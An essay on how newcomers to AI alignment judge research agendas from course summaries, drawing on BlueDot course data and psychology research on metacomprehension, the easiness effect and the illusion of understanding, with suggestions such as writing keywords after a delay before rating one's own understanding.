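# How far to trust opinions formed by reading summaries: novice-expert differences, the illusion of understanding and newcomers to AI alignment

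## What a reader has after a few weeks of summaries

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. Nobody yet has a dependable method for this. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment Course* describes the alignment problem as the open question of how to build AI systems "aligned with our intentions". Researchers disagree about where the difficulty lies, and so about what is worth working on. Many newcomers (people who have read about alignment for weeks or a few months and have not yet done research in it) learn about this disagreement through survey reading, which means reading short accounts of many approaches without working on any of them. They then form opinions about which approaches look promising. Cognitive science can help assess how far to trust those opinions, because psychologists have spent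 decades testing how well people judge their own understanding and how beginners and experienced people sort the same material.

A research agenda is a programme of research with its own account of the alignment problem and how to make progress on it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour one wants from an AI system when humans can no longer judge that behaviour efficiently. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a neural network carries out by examining its internals. AI control is the design of monitoring and restrictions that keep a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical theory of goals and agents, based on the view that engineers cannot make a system safe until they can describe it. Each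 agenda rests on an assumption that may prove wrong. Some interpretability researchers hope that people will learn in time to identify a model's goals from its internals, and much of the appeal of control is that it does not depend on this.

### What the courses consist of

The usual introductory course to AI alignment grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. In summer 2021 EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran it online for 168 participants. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and met for a 90-minute discussion in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. About 120 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, and those who filled in the feedback form reported spending 4.8 hours a week on the course in total.

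BlueDot Impact, the organisation that came out of this work, has since trained 12,000 people across its courses. The June 2024 version of its *AI Alignment* course had eight learning units, followed by four units for participants' own projects. After two introductory units, the course covered roughly one topic a week: reinforcement learning from human feedback, scalable oversight, robustness and control, mechanistic interpretability, and technical governance. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project.

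The newest format, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, is shorter, at 30 hours over six weeks or six days. Each of the six units has two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight peers and an expert facilitator. The course covers much the same agendas as in 2024, with more on evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour). The project is now a separate 25-hour programme, *Technical AI Safety Project*, for which graduates can apply. Someone can therefore finish the 2026 course having only read, written short exercises and talked, whereas half the people on the 2024 course had at least tried to make something by the end. BlueDot's course page gives no attendance or completion figures for the new format.

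The timings in BlueDot Impact's course show how survey reading divides a participant's time. One topic in *Unit 2* allows 25 minutes for three overviews of safety research. Reading on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI models argue opposite answers before a judge, is optional there. Interpretability gets more time, with two hours and 35 minutes in the timetable that accompanies *Unit 1*. In *Unit 6*, participants choose a focus, and the 35 minutes of core resources for that choice are about careers and first projects. The research agendas, such as the one from UK AISI's alignment team, are optional. On the 2024 course, few of the participants BlueDot interviewed did the optional readings.

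Harvard's CS 2881r, a semester-long course on alignment and safety with 65 students in autumn 2025, is a useful contrast to reading summaries because its students had to run experiments. At each lecture a group presented a small experiment, including the dead ends, and students also did a mini-project and a final project. Its teacher, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, still called it a "breadth course" and a "tasting menu" that could not go too deep into any topic in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025). In the student evaluation (Harvard, 2025), the 32 respondents reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class, and only five found it difficult.

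Two of the comments are relevant to what students get from this kind of reading. One student wrote that with 150 or more pages to read, people start skimming early. Another complained that the course took current industry work on AI safety "as gospel" and left too little room for argument. Barak, who works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, had raised the possible conflict of interest himself a few weeks into the term.

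### What participants did with the readings

BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in its June 2024 course. Almost all of them said they finished the mandatory readings each week, often because they felt obliged to their group. Some took notes, and some listened to the audio versions while exercising. Those who read out of order tended to start with whatever looked shortest or easiest. Most used AI models to explain the harder technical material, usually by uploading a paper and asking for simpler language. Part of what they read was therefore a summary that nobody had checked. The models sometimes made things up, and participants found this out only in the discussion session.

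Some also said that having to discuss the material made them realise they understood it less well than they had thought. In a reply to a thread Clifford opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant made a similar point about an earlier run, saying that much of the value came from using a term wrongly and having someone correct it. Neither report includes a number, but both suggest that reading alone had not shown participants what they misunderstood.

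BlueDot's interviewers also asked people to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique by which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, about eight weeks after the unit on it. The answer they hoped for runs like this:

1. People compare several responses to the same prompt.
2. Many such comparisons give each response a score, on the Elo system that chess players use for rankings.
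3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those scores.
4. A training algorithm pushes the original model towards responses with high predicted scores, often with a penalty for changing it too much.

Most interviewees had the outline right: a model trained on internet text produces responses, people rate them, and the model learns to produce more of what people rate highly. Most interviewees also knew that this can encourage flattery, or answers that look right but are wrong. Few could explain in detail how the ratings change the model.

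Recalling a text means repeating what it said, and most of these people could do that in outline. Explaining a mechanism means saying what each step does and why the next one follows, well enough to predict what would happen if a step were different. Evaluating a claim means judging whether it is true or well supported, which usually takes material from outside the text. Evaluation often depends on explanation. For example, a standard worry about RLHF is that the model will learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and earn high predicted scores for responses that no careful person would rate highly. A reader who does not know that there is a reward model can repeat that RLHF "has problems" but cannot understand this one, or see what the penalty in the last step is for. Such a reader may not notice the gap, because people often believe they can explain how something works in more detail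 than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

The interviews are weak evidence. BlueDot did not report how many people it interviewed, eight weeks is long enough for people to forget what they had understood, and the participants who had dropped out did not reply. Their absence probably makes the result look better than it should, since the people who stayed were likely keener.

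Jones's retrospective on the same course suggests the same. Most interviewees could recall the gist of the key techniques. Jones thought most people's research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, had gone from "poor" to "okay". This was a staff member's subjective judgement, based mainly on submitted projects, which half the participants never produced.

### Four kinds of opinion

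"I think debate is promising" can express quite different things. A newcomer may leave a course with an opinion on any of these questions:

1. What does the agenda propose? In debate, two models argue, a human judges, and training rewards the winner. A reader can check an opinion of this kind against the text.
2. Does its argument hold together? The case for debate assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and that the judge will recognise the exposure. A careful reader can find that assumption and ask whether the conclusion follows from it, without leaving the armchair.
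3. Will it work? This is a prediction about models and judges that may not exist yet. Experiments with present models help, but they leave open what Barak, in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), wants people to ask of every safety method: whether it would work better or worse with scale.
4. Does it deserve more effort than a rival? Here one needs a view on whether each of the two will work, and also on what each costs, how many people already work on it and what would go undone.

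After six weeks of summaries, a reader can plausibly know what an agenda proposes. They can also begin to judge whether its argument holds together, if the summary included the argument and not just the conclusion. Most of the evidence for the two remaining questions lies outside the reading list, and experienced people do not find those questions easy either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score competing research proposals, and estimated that two researchers agreed on which was better 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence. These were single proposals answering the same question, so whole agendas might be easier to tell apart, or harder because there is more to disagree about.

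Yet opinions about what deserves effort are the ones a course most encourages. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the 25-hour course where most of its participants begin, offers them "an opinion on which threats matter" and early takes on solutions. This is reasonable for an organisation that wants people to act. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates of that year's course (37%) were later working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start, though BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the 123 would not be doing so without the course. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer reports leaving with a "working map" of threads they had not seriously explored before, and says the unit on interpretability changed what they were working on. That may well have been a good choice. A few hours' reading can show that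 a topic is absorbing and suits one's skills, which is a sound reason to try it, but that is not the same as knowing that the topic is a better choice than the alternatives.

### Confidence, expertise and borrowed views

Calibration is the match between how confident people are in their answers and how often they are right. If a newcomer marks twenty statements about research agendas as 80% certain and sixteen are true, the newcomer is well calibrated. If only eleven are true, the newcomer is overconfident. Checking this requires an answer key. A teacher can write one for questions about what an agenda proposes, but there is no key yet for whether the agenda will work, and there may never be a complete one for whether it deserves more effort than a rival. A newcomer can therefore hold views on these last two questions for years without anything to correct them.

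A novice has little experience in a domain, and an expert has long, tested experience in it. Experimenters separate the two by training or by measured performance. A machine learning professor can therefore be a novice in alignment, although one who will probably learn the technical parts fast. In the survey of AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight.

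Newcomers hold some of their opinions out of deference, which means adopting a view because someone better placed holds it. People in alignment circles contrast this with an inside view, which is based on one's own model of the problem. Reading summaries makes the two hard to tell apart. A reader who feels convinced by a sympathetic summary of AI control may have followed the argument, or may have adopted the summariser's confidence along with the vocabulary, and these can feel much the same.

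### Direct evidence on newcomers

No published study appears to have tested how well participants in an alignment course understood the material and compared their scores with how well they thought they understood it. The closest formal work is *Beyond Prompting* (2026), in which Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen describe a seven-week AI safety course they taught to 35 students at a Japanese university. Nineteen students answered an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen of them said they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The teachers acknowledge that they gave no quizzes before or after the course and did not have the final reports marked blind, so nobody can say whether the sixteen were right about themselves.

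Evaluations of related courses have the same gap. *We Are AI* (2025) reports on a public course of the same name about responsible AI, for people without a technical background. Participants' average ratings of their own understanding, out of ten, rose from about 4.1 to 6.3 in one group and from 4.2 to 5.9 in another, though most still described their grasp of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. These increases would indicate overconfidence only if actual understanding had risen by less, which self-ratings cannot show. Lens Academy's *Superintelligence risk education that scales*, which announces a newer alignment course, argues that most AI safety education measures whether someone read the article when it should measure whether they can explain the idea. The founders are promoting their own course, and their announcement gives no results from the course's first 20 students, but the published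 evaluations support their criticism.

The remaining evidence is scattered testimony. Participants on the 2021 course often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment (roughly, whether a trained model really has the goal its training rewarded, and whether that was the right goal to reward), and BlueDot's interviewers heard of the same confusion three years later. One 2021 participant said they still lacked the knowledge "to form intelligent takes on some things". These people knew they were confused, which if anything suggests decent calibration. Participants who didn't know they were confused would not have mentioned it on a feedback form, so any estimate of how common they are has to rely on experiments in other domains, in which people read about health or explained how a zipper works. Tan and colleagues propose quizzes before and after the next run of their course.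 If they also ask students how sure they are of each answer, they would have a first direct measurement of this unrecognized confusion.

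## Checking which summaries were understood

A newcomer who has read summaries of five research agendas usually has a feeling about which ones made sense. That feeling guides what they reread, and it may also affect which agendas they come to favour, since an agenda that was easy to follow can seem sounder than a harder one. Psychologists call readers' judgement of how well they understood a text metacomprehension, and have been measuring it since the 1980s. Readers are only a little better than chance at telling which texts they understood well and which they understood badly.

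### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design:

1. Each participant reads several texts, often six, usually on unrelated subjects.
2. The participant rates how well he or she understood each text, or predicts a score on a quiz about it.
3. The participant takes a short test on every text, without looking back.
4. The experimenter correlates each participant's ratings with that same participant's scores, then averages the correlations over everyone.

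Relative accuracy is how well a reader's ratings separate the texts they understood better from those they understood worse. It is high when readers score higher on the texts they rated higher. Because the experimenter compares readers only with themselves, being good at tests or generous with ratings doesn't affect it.

The usual statistic is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma. To calculate it, take every possible pair of texts and check whether the one with the higher rating also has the higher score. Leave out ties, then compute:

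gamma = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs)

A reader whose ratings put every pair in the right order gets +1, and one who gets every pair backwards gets −1. Ratings that have nothing to do with the scores average out at 0. Suppose a newcomer ranks five summaries from best to least understood and then takes a quiz on each:

| Summary | Reader's rank | Quiz score |
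|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1 (best understood) | 60 |
| AI control | 2 | 80 |
| Debate | 3 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 70 |
| Agent foundations | 5 (least understood) | 50 |

Five summaries make ten pairs. The ranking is wrong about four of them: evaluations against control, evaluations against interpretability, debate against interpretability, and debate against agent foundations. It is right about the other six, so gamma is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = .20.

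Suppose this reader has time to reread two summaries and picks the two at the bottom of the ranking. One is interpretability, which had the second-best score. The reader doesn't reread debate, which had the worst score, because it felt all right. The reader has caught one of the two weakest summaries, and picking two at random would catch 0.8 of them on average.

A single gamma from five texts is weak evidence, though, because a reader who ranked the texts at random would get .20 or better about 41% of the time. The experiments can detect small correlations only because they average over many readers.

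### How accurate readers are

The average in the published research is close to the value in the example. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found a mean correlation of .24, with a 95% confidence interval from .21 to .26. Earlier reviews had found about .27. Yang Chunliang, Luo Liang and their co-authors later combined 115 studies with 15,889 participants and found .178 for readers who had no special help, according to Beijing Normal University's *BNU Researchers published their research results in Review of Educational Research* (2022). The difference between .18 and .24 matters little to someone deciding what to reread. If both are treated as gammas, the reader puts 59 of every 100 pairs in the right order at .18 and 62 at .24, compared with 50 by chance.

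Some of the inaccuracy may come from the tests. A quiz of five or six questions is a rough measure of what someone understood, and even a reader with perfect insight could not predict how luck would affect the score. In their 2007 review, *Metacomprehension*, Dunlosky and Lipko argued more broadly that the usual method may itself lower accuracy, and they described another under which people did much better. So .24 probably understates what readers know about their own understanding, though it is hard to say by how much. Newcomers who quiz themselves with a handful of questions face the same noise.

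Readers may also find it harder to judge how well they understood alignment summaries than the texts in most experiments, because alignment summaries overlap. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, gave college students six excerpts from one geoscience textbook, on topics such as cave formation and El Niño, and found a mean correlation of .19 among the 188 students with usable data. They note that the correlation approached zero in several other studies that used texts from one textbook or sections of one long passage. Most of the older experiments used unrelated texts. For example, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, whose experiment is discussed below, had people read about Norse settlements, naval warfare and the effects of alcohol on sleep.

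Summaries of alignment agendas share a vocabulary (oversight, deception, misaligned goals) and often open with the same paragraph about why AI might be dangerous. After the fourth summary, a reader may feel familiar with all the agendas because of this shared material, despite having read only once about what distinguishes each one. No one has measured relative accuracy on alignment texts, but it is unlikely to be much above .24.

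### Why the ratings are so poor

Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, explain the low figures with the psychologist Asher Koriat's cue-utilisation framework. According to Koriat, people cannot observe their own understanding directly, so they infer it from cues, and the inference is only as good as the cues. Some cues are available before reading, such as how familiar or interesting the topic seems, how long the text is, and how good readers believe they are at this kind of task. Others come from the reading itself, such as its fluency (how smoothly it went) and how much readers can recall just afterwards. Fluency also affects how far readers trust their own judgement of a claim, which is a separate problem from whether they understood it.

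Readers who judge their understanding by cues from the reading itself can still use the wrong cues. Researchers on text comprehension, following Walter Kintsch, distinguish a reader's memory of the wording, their memory of the individual statements, and their situation model, which is their picture of what the text describes, including connections the text never states. Questions about why something happens, or what would follow in a new case, draw on the situation model. Griffin and colleagues argue that many students think of comprehension as remembering what a text said, so they judge their understanding by how well they remember its statements and feel reassured. Someone who remembers that debate involves two models and a judge can feel that they understand debate without having connected this setup to the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

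The students in Wiley and colleagues' experiment reported what they had based their judgements on. Those who mentioned things like interest, familiarity or how much they remembered had an average accuracy of .11. Those who mentioned being able to explain the topic, connect its ideas or get the point averaged .25. This fits the theory, but .25 is still low, and people are not always right about what they based a judgement on.

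The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about a subject beforehand helps readers judge which summaries they have understood. In some experiments, people with little topic knowledge predicted their results less accurately. But Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, cite work in which students with more prior knowledge learned more yet made less accurate predictions. They give two explanations, which do not fit together very well: knowledgeable students rely on a general sense of familiarity, and they also remember things they expected to forget. The first is more worrying for alignment. A machine learning engineer who has trained neural networks will find most of the words in an interpretability summary familiar, and may rate their understanding of it highly for that reason, although the familiar words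 are not the part that is new. The engineer probably does understand more of it than a philosophy student would, but relative accuracy is about whether the engineer can tell which of the summaries they understood least.

### Writing from memory before rating

A simple change to the procedure makes the ratings a good deal more accurate. The best-known demonstration is *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), in which 66 students in Chicago read six encyclopedia texts of 1,118 to 1,595 words. One group read all six, then saw each title again and wrote five keywords that captured the essence of that text. A second group wrote the keywords immediately after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 7 and answered six questions on it, three about details from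 a single paragraph and three that required an inference.

*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) reports that gamma in the experiment was about .27 for people who wrote no keywords and .70 for those who wrote them after the delay. The share of pairs put in the right order therefore rose from roughly 64% to 85%. Writing the keywords immediately did not produce this gain. All three groups gave their ratings after the last text, so rating late was not enough; readers also had to retrieve something from memory after a gap.

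Thiede and colleagues favour the explanation that much of a text is still active in memory just after reading, so five keywords come easily whether or not the reader has understood it. Once the reader has gone through several other texts, that material has faded, leaving only what the reader had managed to fit together. For a poorly understood text, there may be little to draw on, so the reader notices the difficulty and rates the text lower. *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Anderson and Thiede, 2008) supports this explanation, using written summaries instead of keywords. People who summarised after a delay based their ratings more on the gist of the texts and less on details than people who summarised at once.

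Writing keywords did not in itself teach the students anything, since the three groups did about equally well on the first test. Thiede and colleagues then told each student only their total score and let them choose which texts to reread. The delayed-keyword group was more likely than the others to choose texts its members had rated low, and their ratings were accurate enough to be a useful guide. They reread about as many texts as the other groups but scored higher on a second test. A newcomer with limited time could therefore use the method to choose which summaries to reread.

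### How well the result has held up

Readers probably shouldn't expect .70, because each group had only about 22 students and gammas varied so much between them that the true average could easily be .5 or .9. Delayed summaries gave similar but somewhat smaller figures in two papers from the same laboratory. Accuracy rose from .28 to .60 in Thiede and Anderson's *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, and from .21 to .64 in the 2008 paper. FORRT's *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a follow-up to the keyword experiment. In that attempt, Waldeyer and Roelle (2020) again found that delayed keywords raised relative accuracy.

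Across 26 comparisons of keywords, summaries and related techniques such as concept mapping and rereading, the average correlation was a more modest .41 for readers who used one of the techniques and .14 for readers who did not. All of the comparisons used questions that required inference or application, which may be why the unaided readers did worse than the usual .24. At .41, a reader still puts about 30 pairs in a hundred in the wrong order.

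The method sometimes fails. When Engelen and colleagues tried both keywords and summaries with Dutch sixth-graders, 255 of whom had usable data, accuracy stayed at about .10 whatever the children did. This may not carry over to adults, who summarise better than eleven-year-olds. The tests were also weak, because the questions on each text had low internal consistency and most required only a paraphrase of something the text had stated. Still, the result is some reason for caution about using the method on agenda summaries, since the texts were only about 300 words long, which is closer to the length of many such summaries than an encyclopedia article is. A reader might finish six texts of that length before forgetting the wording of the first.

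Xu and colleagues tested 70 first-year students of English at a Chinese university and found that ratings were more accurate without an interval than with one. This does not count against writing keywords after an interval, because no one in the study wrote keywords. The finding concerns waiting alone, which had not been enough for the Chicago students either. Guessing a text's contents from its title before reading it also made ratings of expository texts less accurate, probably because the students, much like newcomers to alignment, knew too little about the topics to guess well.

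All these tests measure only whether someone understood a text. A reader could get full marks on a summary of debate and still have no idea whether debate will work.

### Trying it on a set of agenda summaries

To use the method, the reader first reads all the summaries without stopping to take notes on each. In the experiments, the delay was the time it took to read the remaining texts, probably half an hour or more for six encyclopedia articles. Five short summaries take much less time, so it seems sensible to wait until the next day before writing anything, although nobody has tested that gap on texts like these. Then, looking only at the titles, the reader writes five keywords or two or three sentences on each agenda, and rates each one from 1 to 7 only after finishing all of them.

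It also helps to decide beforehand what the rating should measure. In four experiments, Griffin and colleagues found that readers judged their understanding more accurately when they expected questions that required making connections rather than memory questions. This was true even when readers learned which kind to expect only after they had finished reading. Readers should therefore rate themselves on a question like "Could I say what would happen in a case the summary doesn't mention?"

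The next step is the quiz, and most of the work is in writing it. Wiley and colleagues set a good example with their question about El Niño, which asked in which weather patterns anchovies would do best off the coast of Peru and Ecuador. The excerpt never mentions anchovies, so students had to combine information about upwelling, water temperature, air pressure and rain from different parts of it. A similar question on AI control might be whether the plan fails if the developers cannot find out what their model's goals are. (It does not, since control is meant for that situation.) One on debate might be what happens to the training if the judge tends to side with whichever model sounds more confident. A mentor or another participant who has read the same summaries can write such questions. An AI model can draft them too, but someone should check its answers against the text, because participants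 in BlueDot's course caught AI models making things up.

Signs that a reader has not understood a summary often appear before the quiz. The clearest is that the title brings nothing to mind. A sign that is easier to miss is keywords that would fit any of the agendas. Someone who writes "safety, misalignment, oversight, risk, powerful AI" under AI control has recalled the introduction that all the summaries share, whereas "monitoring, restrictions, assume the worst, limit damage" could only be about control. Another sign is a list of people, organisations and memorable analogies with nothing about how the approach is supposed to work. A reader who gives every summary a 5 has not judged which ones they understood better, and experimenters have to discard such ratings because they can't be ranked and compared with the scores.

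When summaries are hard to tell apart, drawing may help more than writing keywords. Wiley and colleagues told half their students to sketch the process each excerpt described as they read, with boxes and arrows if they liked. Those students rated their understanding more accurately and scored higher on the tests. Only 30% of the sketches included an important causal idea, relation or comparison, and these were associated with better scores. The others mostly showed objects. A sketch of debate that showed only two robots and a judge would also lack a causal idea, which an arrow showing how the verdict affects the models would add. The gain from sketching was modest, and Wiley and colleagues suspect that brief instructions that work in the laboratory may be too weak for real course material, where topics overlap.

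Mentors should be careful about judging a newcomer's understanding from what he or she has written. Engelen and colleagues showed teachers the keywords or summaries their own pupils had written and asked how well each pupil had learned each text. The teachers had the texts and the test questions, yet their judgements were unrelated to the scores (an average correlation of −.02). When they didn't know whose work they were judging, the correlation was .23 for keywords and −.10 for summaries. The useful cue may be how hard the words were to produce, which only the writer can feel. A mentor in alignment would be reading the work of adults and might do better, but asking the newcomer two or three questions is likely to reveal more than reading his or her summary.

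Neither keywords nor sketches have reduced overconfidence much. Waldeyer and Roelle found that delayed keywords improved the order of people's ratings but did not reduce their bias. In Wiley and colleagues' experiment, students predicted that they would get about 51% of the questions right and got about 38%, and those who sketched were as overconfident as those who did not. The questions were fair, since five people who answered them with the text open got 92%. Guessing among four options, as in the anchovy question, would give 25%. A newcomer who finishes the exercise convinced that they understood AI control better than the other agendas may be right and still be unable to answer most questions about it.

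## Allowing for how easy the summaries were to read

Newcomers who have checked which summaries they understood still have to decide how far to trust their own judgement of the claims. The easiness effect is the tendency to trust one's own judgement of a scientific claim more, and experts less, because the text was easy to read. It matters when surveying a field through summaries because people write summaries to be easy to read.

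### The same claim in easier words

Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, ran two experiments in which laypeople read short arguments for claims about the causes of medical problems. The researchers invented the claims so that no reader would already know about them. Some arguments were full of technical terms, and others used familiar words instead. Readers found the easier arguments more persuasive, were more confident in their own evaluation and were less inclined to turn to an expert. Replacing the technical terms made the arguments easier to follow but added no evidence that the claims were true.

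In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues found the same with real articles. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016), 73 Germans with no scientific training read two articles from popular science magazines and two from magazines for experts. They then said how they would advise a friend with a health question on the same subject. After the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and were less keen to consult someone more knowledgeable. Using real articles is closer to how people really read, but popular articles differ from expert ones in more than vocabulary. They may leave out doubts, for example, so ease of reading may not explain the whole difference.

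Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe the earlier effects as medium to large for how readers evaluated claims. Their experiment tested whether the effect holds when readers already have an opinion. The 43 students in the final sample all believed strongly that people are causing climate change, and none studied a related science. Each read four texts of about 240 words. The claimed cause was human in two of them (methane emissions or deforestation) and natural in the other two (solar cycles or changes in the earth's orbit). In each pair, one text was easy and the other was full of technical terms and abbreviations, but the claim was always in plain words.

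The students rated everything from 1 to 7. Their average agreement with the claims was about 4.1 before reading, and it rose to 4.4 after the easy texts and fell to 3.9 after the difficult ones, so a good part of the gap came from people becoming more doubtful after difficult texts. They rated the writers of easy texts as more credible (4.3 against 3.5). After reading easy texts, they were also more confident that they could judge the claim with their current knowledge (just under 4.0 against 3.3) and wanted slightly less to rely on an expert (4.3 against 4.6).

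All these differences came from the texts that fitted what the students already believed. When a text named the sun or the earth's orbit as the cause, how easy it was to read made no detectable difference to agreement, credibility, trust in one's own judgement or the wish for an expert. The researchers suggest that reading a claim they disagreed with reminded the students how little they knew. With 43 people, the study could have missed a smaller effect on unwelcome claims, and the evidence that ease of reading affected agreement more for welcome claims was only borderline (p = .066). The unwelcome claims also contradicted a famous scientific consensus. Alignment has no such consensus about which agenda will work, so newcomers may be less wary when they read about an agenda they doubt.

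Scharrer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael on political policies, which gave a different result. Simple language strengthened both people's liking for policies that matched their politics and their rejection of opposing ones. Choosing between research agendas depends partly on facts and partly on priorities, so either pattern might apply. Both patterns suggest caution about an easy summary of an agenda that already appealed to the reader. For instance, an engineer who likes building safeguards should be more suspicious when a summary of AI control convinces them than when a summary of agent foundations does.

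Readers are unlikely to notice the effect in themselves. When the students explained their verdicts in a letter to an imaginary friend, about a third of those who had read a difficult text mentioned how hard it was to understand, but only a few of those who had read an easy text mentioned how easy it was.

### Warning people does little

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, looked for the effect in animated videos and tried to remove it. They took four published studies in social and political psychology and made two videos of about two minutes on each. One was based on the scientific abstract and the other on a plain-language summary. The 179 participants, university students who were not studying psychology, saw all four videos in one style and rated each from 1 to 7:

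| What students rated | Plain-language videos | Scientific videos |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

The difference in trustworthiness is a little under 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the difference in confidence about evaluating the study is about 0.3. The difference in the last row could easily be chance. The plain-language videos made students somewhat less cautious, but the average student still leaned towards doubting that they could evaluate the study, since 4 is the middle of the scale.

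About half the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect, its causes and how to resist it. The video made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Salzmann and colleagues note that most of the videos that have reduced other biases were about half an hour or longer, and that students watching at home may not have paid attention. Still, reading a few paragraphs about the easiness effect probably does not protect anyone from it.

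Salzmann and colleagues review earlier attempts, which had mixed results. Telling readers that a topic was complex or that a claim was controversial weakened the effect without removing it. Labelling a text as disputed by fact-checkers made readers agree with it less and want expert advice more, but easy texts still persuaded them more than difficult ones. One of the two usual explanations is that people take a simple text as a sign that the subject is simple, which fits the partial success of the warnings about complexity. The other is that people are more inclined to believe what feels familiar, and a text that reads smoothly feels familiar. Warnings about complexity would do less to counter that sense of familiarity.

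Difficulty can also make a text more credible. Thomm and Bromme found that readers put more trust in texts with references and details of method. When Jonas and colleagues compared these scientific features directly with easy language, the features raised credibility but easy language did not. A newcomer might therefore trust a summary of agent foundations because it has theorems in it, and a summary of AI control because it reads like a sensible security plan, though neither is a good reason.

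### When the extra trust is unwarranted

Simplifying a text usually helps people understand it. Salzmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Bredbenner and Simon in which plain-language summaries and video abstracts produced better comprehension than published abstracts. People who understand more have some reason to be more confident. The experiments on the easiness effect measured how much people trusted themselves, but did not test whether readers of easy texts became worse at telling true claims from false ones. Whether the added trust is a mistake depends on what people are judging.

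Someone who can't understand a technical version of the case for debate can't check whether the conclusion follows from the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A clear version lets readers check this, so they are right to trust their judgment of the reasoning more. But testing the assumption itself takes experiments, and rewriting the argument in plain words doesn't add any. A short summary may even include fewer, because its author has cut them to save space. Readers who become more confident that debate will work because the summary was clear therefore have no new evidence for that confidence.

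When researchers explain their own work clearly, that is some evidence that the work is good, because people who understand a subject well can often explain it simply, and confused ideas are hard to explain. A clear course summary is much weaker evidence, because a good teacher can write an equally clear page about every agenda, including those that will fail.

The wish to consult an expert is harder to assess. In the medical experiments, an expert could presumably have settled the matter. Nobody yet knows which alignment agendas will work, so a newcomer who feels less need to ask someone isn't ignoring a known answer. But an experienced researcher could still say which experiments have failed and what the summary left out, which the newcomer can't learn from the summary alone.

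### Wrong explanations that feel understood

Feeling that you understand an explanation tells you very little about whether it is correct. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same voice, visuals and examples. One correctly explained that a force changes an object's motion and that an object can keep moving at a steady speed with no force acting on it. The other taught the common misconception that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. They assigned 149 trainee primary teachers, most of whom had taken no physics in their last three years at school, to one video or the other.

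Both groups were equally convinced that the video was correct and clear, that they had understood force and that they didn't need to learn more. On a scale where 1 is the strongest conviction and 5 the weakest, the average was 1.66 for the wrong video and 1.71 for the right one. But students who saw the wrong video chose 65% of the answers that fitted the mistake, up from 34% beforehand, while those who saw the right one chose 35%. The researchers had expected students to feel they understood the wrong video better, because it matches everyday experience, but they didn't. The students may have assumed that a video from their own physics course would be correct, which would have made both groups more trusting than they would be on YouTube. Newcomers to AI alignment probably make a similar assumption about a course's reading list.

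Some explanations in alignment also appeal to everyday experience. A summary might say that a model trained to earn reward will want reward, as a dog wants treats. This is easy to follow, but it assumes an answer to the question of inner alignment (whether the model ends up with that goal). A reader could feel that they understood the problem without learning that this question exists.

In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) tested whether a task after a video makes people more realistic about their understanding. Students on a similar course watched a correct 7.5-minute video about energy. Some then had 30 minutes to apply its four main points to two new cases, a car driving up a hill and a wind turbine powering a lamp. Their belief that they had understood fell from 3.60 after the video to 3.30 after the task, on a scale where 5 is the strongest.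 Students who only watched the video averaged 3.59 straight after it, and the researchers did not ask them again that day. Both groups got about half the answers right on a knowledge test. The task seems to have made students less sure that they had understood, without teaching them more.

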